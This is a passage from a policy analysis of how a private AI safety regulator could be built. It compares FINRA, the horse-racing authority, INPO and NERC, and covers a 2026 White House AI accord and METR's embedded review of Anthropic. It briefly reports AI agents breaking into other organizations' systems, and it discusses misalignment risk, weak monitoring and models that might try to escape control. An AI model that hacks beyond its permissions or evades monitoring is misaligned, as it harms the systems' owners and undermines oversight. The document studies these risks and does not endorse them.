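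The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on June 2, 2025. The same day, FINRA asked the SEC to approve a rule giving firms time to seek review before certain sanctions took effect, according to Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025). The wider constitutional questions went back to the trial court. Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's case there in April 2026, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Alpine planned another appeal.

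An AI body's closest equivalent to expulsion would be an order keeping a model off the market. A developer could argue that a four-month delay would ruin the launch, so a government agency must agree before the order takes effect. This argument is weaker than Alpine's, because the developer could keep selling its older models. It would be stronger against the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis mentioned, which could stop work at several companies at once.

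### The horse-racing cases

The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority is the best guide to how courts would treat a new body. Congress set up this private nonprofit in 2020 to write and enforce rules on doping and track safety. Congress copied the design from securities regulation and made the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) the authority's supervisor. Five of the nine board members come from outside the racing industry.

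The SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules, but the FTC could originally only approve or reject the rules of the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body modeled on FINRA. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the horseracing law for that reason in November 2022. Within weeks, Congress gave the FTC the power to rewrite the authority's rules, in nearly the same words as the securities statute.

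That satisfied every court on the rules, but the courts still disagree on enforcement. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, upheld the whole law, most recently in December 2025. It reasoned that the FTC can set the procedures for investigations and decide any penalty afresh. The Fifth Circuit disagreed again on June 11, 2026. According to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*, the court objected to a private body issuing subpoenas, conducting searches, and imposing suspensions and fines. In the court's view, later review by the FTC does not cure this because the private body has already used the government's power by then.

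The Justice Department sided with the private regulator, and its August 28 brief, *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026), asks the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's decision and settle the conflict. Petitions from the government and the racing authority were then pending. If the Court grants them and agrees with the Fifth Circuit, a private AI body could still write standards and test models, but a public agency might have to start investigations and impose penalties. Such a ruling could also threaten FINRA, although the SEC has more control over it than the FTC has over the racing authority. The SEC can, for instance, remove a self-regulator's directors or cancel its registration.

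A private regulator can also be challenged over who appoints its board. The Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint officials with significant federal power. The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the racing authority's directors hold such power whatever the law calls them, since the government should not be able to escape the rule by setting up a corporation. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument, reasoning that a private body's directors cannot be federal officers. Hassabis did not say who would appoint his board. Appointment by a cabinet secretary would be safest in court but would bring the board closer to the politics he wanted it to avoid.

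### What an executive order can create

An executive order directs federal agencies. It binds a private company only if Congress or the Constitution has given the president power over the matter. In 1952, for example, President Truman ordered the seizure of the steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court struck down the order because no law allowed it. The current Court has expanded the president's control over the executive branch, but in 2026 it rejected an order to end birthright citizenship, according to the law firm MoloLamken's review of the term.

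A voluntary standards body needs little from the president. Anyone can found a nonprofit, and AI companies can sign contracts promising to fund it and submit their models. An executive order could direct CAISI to share its methods, let cleared staff see information about classified threats, and direct agencies to consider the body's test results when they buy AI. The body would have to be truly private, because federal law forbids agencies to set up a corporation to act for the government unless Congress has specifically allowed it.

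| Question | FINRA | An AI body resting on an executive order alone |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | FINRA proposes; the SEC approves and can rewrite | The body, with advice from agencies |
| Who does the checking? | FINRA's examiners, who can demand records | The body's testers, on models that members agree to share |
| Who pays? | Member firms, through compulsory fees | Members, by contract |
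| Is joining compulsory? | Yes, for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | No |
| What happens to a firm that refuses or fails? | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the industry | Loss of membership, and perhaps of some federal sales |
| Who oversees the overseer? | The SEC, then the federal courts | An agency with whatever say the members accept |

The right-hand column could change if the president found an existing law to rely on. Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers report on their most powerful models. Trump's administration used export controls to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. A legally aggressive option would be to exempt members of the new body from such controls, which would make membership very attractive. That might hold up in court for sales abroad and to foreigners. But export law is a poor fit for regulating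 domestic users, such as a hospital in Ohio, and a court could well say that Congress never meant it for that purpose.

Compulsory membership for the American market, the second phase of Hassabis's plan, would therefore need a statute. A duty to pay fees, a power to demand records from a company that never joined, and dependable protection from antitrust suits would need one too. A statute would also be harder for a later president to cancel.

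### The SEC as a supervisor of model safety

The Treasury wanted the new body to report to the SEC, which has supervised private regulators for almost 90 years. But the law lets the SEC register only exchanges, associations of brokers and dealers, and a few other kinds of financial body. An association of AI developers is none of these, so the SEC would have relevant experience but no legal power over it unless Congress extended the SEC's authority.

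The SEC's purpose also does not fit AI safety oversight, because the agency exists to protect investors and keep markets fair. A developer could satisfy the disclosure rules by fully warning its shareholders that its model helps people make pathogens, without reducing the danger.

The constitutional problem is less obvious and, I think, more serious. Courts want the supervising agency to be able to decide a case afresh. The Justice Department's brief gives the example of a jockey whom the racing authority punishes for whipping a horse too often. The FTC can check that decision by watching a video of the race. But suppose an AI standards body fails Tern's model because it can break into infusion pumps. To check that finding, the SEC would need access to the model, a copy of the pump's software and people who can run the attack. If it just accepted the body's report, its review would be mostly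 a formality, and Tern's lawyers would object to that.

CAISI could rerun the test, but it has no power to regulate. Congress could have CAISI check the science and the SEC or another agency make the decision. That would be clumsy, but less so than training securities lawyers to run the test themselves.

The SEC has been taking work back from private regulators. On November 20, 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a vast record of orders and trades that FINRA and the exchanges had jointly run, citing cost overruns and problems with funding and governance. Sharing AI testing equipment would raise the same difficulty, since several organizations would have to agree on who pays for it and who is in charge.

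Federal supervision would now also expose a private AI oversight body to pressure from the White House. Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* reported that the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that presidents may fire members of independent agencies at will; MoloLamken notes an exception for the Federal Reserve. A president unhappy with how the AI body treated a favored company could fire the commissioners who supervise the body and can overrule it. Congress can't solve this by making the body more independent of its supervisor, because a private body with real power over companies is lawful only under that supervision.

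## The White House Accord of September 2026

About a month after the draft order for an industry-funded regulator stalled, the White House settled for a one-page set of promises. President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed it on September 29, 2026, after a lunch with nearly two dozen technology executives.

### Four steps

The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. According to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies had joined the voluntary commitments of 2023.

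The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company is to take four steps:

1. Set up internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
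2. Give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended."
4. Have an independent committee of the board of directors receive the reports and make sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet to establish standards and best practices. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

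Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that House Speaker Mike Johnson described it more modestly as a statement of principles. The accord has no legal force. Its wording is also inconsistent. The four steps are things companies "should" do, as Eastland noted in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, but the closing sentence declares that the signers are committed to doing them.

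Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to use independent evaluators, so the accord was a bigger change for the administration than for them. Officials had distrusted the groups best able to do these evaluations because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favor slowing AI development. David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience." But AI agents had been breaking into other organizations' systems for months, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. In a Quinnipiac poll that Eastland cites, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI.

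### What the page leaves open

The accord does not define a qualified auditor. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that the accord does not settle who chooses the auditor or which standards apply. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, also found no common testing method. A company could hire a laboratory with years of experience testing models, or a consulting firm with no such experience.

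The phrase "operating as intended" is a bigger problem, because the company decides what it intends. Suppose Tern Labs, the imaginary maker of the infusion-pump model, installs a filter to refuse any request that names a medical device. An auditor tries 500 such requests, the filter blocks them all, and Tern passes. The auditor would have done what the accord requires, but a user could still get the attack by describing the pump without naming it.

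A better question would be whether the model is safe enough, but there is no agreed way to answer it. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature. An accountant checks a company's books against rules set before the audit begins, but AI companies do not make standardized safety claims that an outsider could check, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

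The signers made no promises about how much access auditors would get, so an auditor who only reads a summary would satisfy the third step, as would one who works in the company's offices. The findings go to the board committee, and the company doesn't have to show them to the government or the public.

The accord sets no penalty for a breach. Trump said the companies had a lot to lose and would be "policing each other." Musk likewise said that "grading each other's homework" was better than companies grading only their own, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). But the four steps don't give signers the right to inspect one another, whereas operators of American nuclear plants inspect one another's plants in peer reviews. Trump also said that the Justice Department and the FBI provided regulation automatically. They can pursue hacking cases, but skipping an audit is not a crime. The FTC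 is a more plausible enforcer because it can treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would have trouble proving that a company broke a promise this vague.

### Clayton's task force and the first auditors

On the day of the signing, Trump promised to name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). On October 4 he put Jay Clayton in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists three other members: FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon.

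This is probably the committee Trump had in mind, but its job is much broader than checking on six companies. It coordinates the government's dealings with consumers, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and the AI industry. Clayton seems to prioritize speed. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). He had also rejected calls for a pause. Still, on December 3 administration officials and the signers set the first date for the third step, a December 31 deadline for hiring external auditors.

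Anthropic had named its evaluators by then. On October 15 it announced that six METR employees would get company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models stayed off limits. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access:

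- Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier.
- Those in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require narrow redactions and the evaluators can object to them publicly.
- METR, in the third tier, has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

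Anthropic was also working with Accenture and talking to Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into. OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement with embedded evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

| Question | The accord | Anthropic's arrangement with METR |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The signers, at their meetings | No common standard; METR uses its own judgment |
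| Who does the checking? | An internal team and an outside auditor | Anthropic's own staff and six METR employees |
| Who pays? | Not stated | METR's donors |
| Is joining compulsory? | No | No |
| What happens to a firm that refuses or fails? | No penalty; a board committee sees to repairs | METR can publish its criticism |
| Who oversees the overseer? | Nobody | Nobody outside the two organizations |

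Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers have given it free use of their models. This removes the usual worry about auditors who depend on fees, but METR still depends on developers for access. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says the arrangement falls far short of bank supervision. Anthropic could end METR's access by changing its policy, whereas a bank cannot remove its examiners.

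### What METR could establish about Anthropic

In fall 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. They show how much a review depends on its terms, but not how well embedded evaluators perform, because work on both began before the new arrangement.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on October 20. It examined the claim that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this claim with eight others, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from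 milder kinds. If the severe kind did exist, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July. But the reviewers based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and limited abilities provide less reassurance as models become more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

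The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders could not have learned this from the published report, and that alone made the review worthwhile. The public still cannot see the examples and has to rely on METR's account of what they imply.

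The review was also fairly lightweight and relied solely on the report, so METR could check Anthropic's reasoning but not whether Anthropic had left something out of the internal version too. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback led only to minor changes that did not affect their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a company with more to hide could use the same veto, and the public might never find out that a review had happened.

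METR got much more access for the second review. Four researchers spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

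Deeper access made METR's opinion better informed, but this time Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so everyone else saw less of the basis for that opinion. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the material could have helped competitors speed up their research. The terms allowed METR to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers knew that something was missing.

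Reviews can also lead a company to correct itself. In May, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion of part of Anthropic's February risk report but found the evidence for it inadequate. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version as a result, which the accord would not have required.

### When competitors agree to be careful

Under the accord, direct competitors meet to set standards, which raises an antitrust question. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared technical standard against the harm to competition. When competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, however, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits against its harm.

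Under antitrust law, an agreement to test every model for hacking ability before release would probably be lawful, but an agreement not to train a larger model before July looks much more like a limit on output. Some standards fall in between, such as an audit so expensive that only the six signers can afford it. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its code, and in 1988 the Supreme Court let the antitrust case against them proceed.

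The companies' good intentions would be a weak defense in an antitrust suit. In the 1970s, a society of engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, and the Supreme Court ruled that the Sherman Act does not let competitors decide that competition itself is unsafe. Trump's signature wouldn't protect the companies either. The Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known about it and gone along with it. Ferguson's place on the task force makes a suit by the FTC less likely, but customers and smaller rivals can still sue for three times their losses.

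OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in September that they had slowed some of their training to improve safety, which did not violate antitrust law if each company decided alone. Sacks told AI leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission," and he was right that a company can legally slow down on its own. But Amodei had called for the whole industry to slow down, and a developer that stops alone may lose customers to one that does not.

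Congress could solve the antitrust problem by passing an exemption or by requiring every developer to pause, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. A narrower option is the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they act under a voluntary agreement that federal officials have approved for national defense. The Trump administration used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. Using it for an AI slowdown would be legally uncertain, and the current White House does not want a slowdown.

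### First step or substitute

The best argument for the accord is that its signers include Meta and xAI, which their rivals' planned monitoring body could not compel to join. Both companies have now publicly accepted outside audits, and will find it harder to call such audits unworkable if Congress proposes to require them. Auditors also need practice, and Cotra's objection suggests that a detailed law written today might lock in bad tests. Amodei called the accord "a start," and Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards.

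Critics think the accord lets the government avoid going further. Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that it makes industry self-regulation Washington's official response to the summer's safety failures. Sacks seemed satisfied, announcing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

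The stronger charge, that the accord displaced binding rules, is hard to support because the draft order had stalled before anyone signed, and bills to make audits compulsory kept advancing in Congress afterward. The accord may still have removed a reason to revive the order, since Trump could go into the midterms with an agreement already signed. The precedent isn't encouraging, since the executive order that followed the 2023 commitments lasted less than 15 months. However, the accord doesn't affect state law, including Illinois's requirement for annual outside audits.

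## Industry safety bodies in nuclear and electric power

President Trump said the companies that signed his accord would be policing each other. American nuclear utilities have done something close to that since 1979, through an industry body that still has no legal power over them. Electric companies have written shared rules for the power grid since 1968, and those rules have been compulsory since 2007.

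### Hostages of each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The health effects were very minor, but a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, on top of stricter federal rules. Two months after the commission reported, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The best-known study of what followed is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on well over a hundred interviews. The title describes the utilities' position. A second accident anywhere might have turned the public against every plant in the country, so each utility had reason to worry about safety at the others. People in the industry told Rees that before 1979 each utility had behaved like an "independent barony."

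Every company licensed to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO continuously. INPO has 22 members and an operating budget of about $110 million, mostly from dues, according to its own account in *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. INPO's board consists of its own chief executive and the heads of member companies. Unlike FINRA's board, it has no public majority. An advisory council of outsiders can comment but has no decision-making power.

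### How a plant review works

The most detailed public description of an INPO review comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. A review team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants just for that review.

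1. The team spends two weeks studying data that the plant has sent.
2. It spends two weeks at the plant, watching people work. A maintenance supervisor from Georgia might watch a crew in Michigan replace a pump. Control room operators also have to handle emergencies in a simulator.
3. It takes a week to write its report and perhaps another to go through it with INPO's president.
4. The plant replies with a plan for each problem, and INPO checks whether the plan worked.

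INPO avoids checklists because it wants plants to do more than comply with rules. A plant can follow every federal rule and still have a control room where staff are reluctant to question the shift manager.

Since 2021 INPO has alternated full reviews with smaller visits, so it visits each plant about every two years. At a plant with a good record, the core team for the smaller visit is four people. INPO also monitors data from every plant between visits. When something goes wrong, the plant must report it, within six business days in the most urgent cases. INPO shares the lesson with the other members, and they must act on its most important recommendations.

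Borrowed staff keep INPO's knowledge current and take ideas from other plants back to their own. INPO also matches industry salaries for its own staff, which CAISI cannot do.

### Who sees the grade

Each plant gets a grade from 1, the best, to 5. The utility's chief executive hears the results at a closing meeting. At an annual conference, INPO's president shows the chief executives every plant's grade in a private room. At the time of the oil spill commission's report, about 40 percent of plants had a 1, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to stand up and explain why. At dinner that evening, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

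The grade also affects what a plant pays for insurance. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants and charges less for well-graded ones. INPO says it gives the insurer copies of its reports, while the commission wrote that the insurer could only look at the ratings in INPO's office. The insurer also requires owners to belong to INPO or prove that they have equivalent oversight, which no owner has tried to do. INPO membership is voluntary, but because the NRC requires plants to carry property insurance, a company that quit could put its license at risk.

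The public never sees the grades. INPO argues that publishing its reports would make workers less candid and managers more defensive. This is plausible, since an operator is more likely to admit to a colleague than to a newspaper that a procedure is routinely skipped. But people who live near a plant cannot find out that it has a 4, and outsiders have to rely on INPO's own account of how the industry is doing. In January 2025 INPO wrote that its goal of halving the number of consequential events, which can be precursors of serious accidents, was proving "challenging." A year later INPO executive Jeff Place said in an interview, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), that the industry had beaten its annual targets every year. Both statements could be true, but the figures needed to check them are private.

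Secrecy has also affected what the government publishes. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the GAO, the audit office of Congress, found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC had dropped a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the plants privately. That was a small share, since the NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year, but the GAO told the agency to publish such notices even when INPO had sent its own warning.

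### The regulator in the background

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania illustrates both INPO's influence and its limits. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported serious problems there, including workers asleep on the job. INPO followed up with letters, meetings and more inspections, but the plant kept running until the NRC ordered it shut in 1987. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, proposed a plan for restarting, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. The oil spill commission traces INPO's clout to this episode. INPO's criticism was probably harsher than the NRC's would have been, but more than two years of it had failed to fix the plant.

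In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut other plants or delay their opening, according to testimony by its head, Jim Ellis, reported in World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Those companies also knew that the NRC could order them to do so.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) deliberately keep their distance. Under the NRC's *Memorandum of Agreement* (2007), which is not legally binding, federal inspectors may read INPO's reports at the plant. The NRC steps in only if a problem is serious and there is no other reasonable way to get it fixed. If the NRC punished utilities for everything INPO found, utilities would start hiding problems from INPO. But INPO must make sure the NRC learns of any violation of federal rules that a utility fails to report.

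INPO seems to be stricter than the NRC. For 2025, the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its top category and none in its bottom three, according to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026). Place told Gallier that just under 70 percent of stations were in INPO's top category. The two figures cover slightly different groups of plants, because INPO's includes some foreign ones. INPO also measures plants against a higher standard, which is the reason for having a second body.

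Regulators can use good private inspections as an excuse to weaken their own. In 1982 the NRC cut one type of special inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing something similar. In 2026 it proposed cutting its annual inspection hours by 40 percent, according to *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026). The inspectors stationed permanently at plants would stay. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's own safety culture, and has called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does."

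New reactor companies are mostly staying out of INPO. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) found that only one of nine firms in a federal pilot program for new reactors had joined INPO's program for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later. An adviser to one firm, Aalo Atomics, thought it was too early to commit before the NRC had decided how to oversee very small reactors. Many newcomers have never run a plant and have no experience of INPO saving them money. Some also worry about trade secrets, and INPO has been negotiating nondisclosure agreements with them. If inspections shrink while these firms remain outside INPO, some new reactors could have less supervision from both government and industry.

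### How much credit INPO deserves

In the 1980s a typical American reactor produced about 63 percent of its maximum possible power in a year, and by 2010 about 91 percent, according to Ellis's testimony. The average reactor went from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year to none. Workers' exposure to radiation fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every utility joined, so there are no non-member plants for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators gained decades of experience.

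Changes in ownership also contributed. From the late 1990s, many states deregulated electricity, and a few large companies bought up reactors. NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, a summary of research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, links these changes to a 10-point rise in operating efficiency, which is large compared with the overall rise of 28 points.

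More operating hours often accompany better safety but do not measure it. Hausman (2014), in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, found that safety had held steady after deregulation and perhaps improved. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* reexamined the data on emergency shutdowns and found that selling plants to new owners had an effect on safety that was either small or statistically indistinguishable from zero. Economists thus disagree about a change that affected only some plants. A precise estimate of INPO's effect is unlikely, because INPO affected all plants and left none for comparison.

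The industry's own accounts give INPO only part of the credit. Place gives most of it to the utilities. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's lobbying group, NEI, credits the utilities, the NRC, INPO and better use of risk analysis.

INPO has also missed problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the coolant. Both the NRC and INPO had been inspecting the plant for years. In 2003 INPO began visiting plants to look for such leaks. Overall, INPO has probably made reactors safer. The Peach Bottom case and the grades suggest this, but they are better evidence of how the pressure works than of how much it achieves.

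### The grid before and after August 2003

The owner of Davis-Besse was FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility that was about to have a worse problem.

Electric companies share a grid, and a failure in one company's territory can spread to its neighbors within seconds. After a 1965 blackout cut off power to about 30 million people in the Northeast and Ontario, the industry founded the National Electric Reliability Council in 1968, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Its early standards were sensible but voluntary. Under one of them, operators were to run the system so that losing any one line or power plant would not bring down the rest. NERC relied on peer pressure for compliance, much as INPO does.

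That worked tolerably well while most utilities were regional monopolies that helped each other out. In the 1990s, competition in wholesale power turned some of them into rivals, and a utility that kept spare capacity for a neighbor's emergency took on a cost that a rival might avoid. After two large blackouts in the West in 1996, NERC itself began asking for mandatory standards. Bills to create them were before Congress by 1999, but none passed.

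On August 14, 2003, an alarm system failed in FirstEnergy's control room, and the operators didn't notice. Three of the company's high-voltage lines sagged into trees that it had not trimmed. Other lines took on the extra load and failed in turn. By late afternoon about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario had no power. A joint American and Canadian task force found that FirstEnergy had violated several NERC policies. Its first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory, with penalties.

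Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, nearly two years after the blackout, because the provision was part of a much larger energy bill that had trouble passing. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity sales, chose NERC as the official standards body in 2006. The first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007.

The grid's rules took 39 years to go from voluntary to compulsory. Demis Hassabis wants the AI standards body he proposes to make the same change once its tests have been shown to work. NERC had the technical standards long before 2003, but no law made them compulsory, and a proposal for one stalled in Congress until after the blackout that year.

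### Drafting and approving a standard

If engineers think power plants should have to prove they can run in extreme cold, a team made up mostly of industry experts drafts a standard, and anyone can comment. Companies and other interested groups then vote in blocs, to keep large utilities from outvoting everyone else. A draft that wins a two-thirds majority goes to NERC's trustees, who must be independent of the industry, and then to FERC.

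FERC can approve a proposed standard or send it back. It can also order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject, but it cannot write one itself. The SEC, by contrast, can rewrite FINRA's rules. Congress wanted people who run the grid to draft its rules, because a badly written rule could cause a blackout.

This gives the industry a lot of control over how quickly standards are adopted. In February 2011, a cold spell knocked out power plants across Texas and the Southwest. FERC and NERC staff recommended better winter preparation, but NERC issued guidance instead of a binding standard. In February 2021, a much worse storm froze plants and gas wells, and more than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. At least 210 died, many of them from cold. FERC approved the first standards on winter preparation that August, and they took effect in April 2023, 12 years after the 2011 outages.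 It approved stricter versions in 2023 and 2024 but ordered further changes both times.

NERC can produce standards much faster when FERC sets a deadline. After gunmen fired on a substation near San Jose, California, in 2013, FERC gave NERC 90 days to produce a standard on physical security, and NERC met the deadline. NERC's trustees can also get around a failed vote on a standard that FERC has ordered, as they did in 2024 for a rule on solar and wind plants.

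The maximum fine is more than $1.5 million per violation per day, but actual fines are usually far smaller. The largest include $25 million for Florida Power & Light in 2009, after a blackout in south Florida, and $10 million in 2019 for 127 cybersecurity violations by a company that NERC did not name but reporters identified as Duke Energy. A fine cannot take effect until at least 31 days after NERC sends the case to FERC, which can review it on its own initiative. FINRA's rules did not guarantee a similar delay to Alpine Securities, the brokerage that FINRA tried to expel.

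No American blackout in the two decades after 2003 was nearly as large as the one that year. The standards on tree trimming and operator training probably helped, though utilities also had other reasons to prevent another. The cold-weather failures show that mandatory standards protect people only against the dangers they already cover.

Both the NRC and NERC are responsible for cybersecurity rules at nuclear plants, according to the NRC's *Memorandum of Understanding* with NERC. The two systems otherwise have little in common.

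| Question | INPO | NERC |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | INPO, with its members | Industry experts draft and vote; FERC approves or sends back |
| Who does the checking? | INPO's staff and employees of other utilities | NERC and six regional bodies |
| Who pays? | Member utilities | Electricity customers, through utilities; FERC approves the budget |
| Is joining compulsory? | No, though insurance makes it hard to refuse | Yes |
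| What happens to a firm that refuses or fails? | Pressure from other chief executives, higher premiums, suspension | Fines and orders to fix the problem |
| Who oversees the overseer? | A board of utility executives; the NRC watches from outside | FERC, then the federal courts |

### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Frontier developers are few enough for a body like INPO; the White House accord covered only six companies. But unlike a reactor operator, a company in another country can publish a powerful model without anyone's permission, so a small club of American developers would leave out some of the firms it most needs. NERC's experience suggests that the number of companies matters less when standards have the force of law, since its standards bind well over a thousand.

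It is less clear whether AI developers share a reputation as nuclear utilities did. Trouble at one developer can spread to another. In June 2026 the government took Anthropic's models offline and, within two weeks, asked OpenAI to limit its next release. But after an accident, an AI developer could take a competitor's customers, which a utility in 1979 could not do, and might even advertise its better safety record. Competition doesn't have to ruin an industry safety body, since INPO survived deregulation and its members still share safety information in places where they compete. But they had cooperated for almost two decades before deregulation, while AI developers would have to start cooperating when they are already competing.

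A private AI safety body would lack a strong regulator to back it. INPO could rely on the NRC's power to close a plant, and NERC's standards are binding because FERC approves them. CAISI can neither shut down a developer nor make standards binding. Commerce has used export controls in a similar way, but imposing them without warning does little to support a private inspector, because a company cannot tell whether a good grade will protect it. Insurers could supply some of the pressure by refusing to cover badly run developers. They would have much more influence if the law required developers to carry insurance, as it does for reactors.

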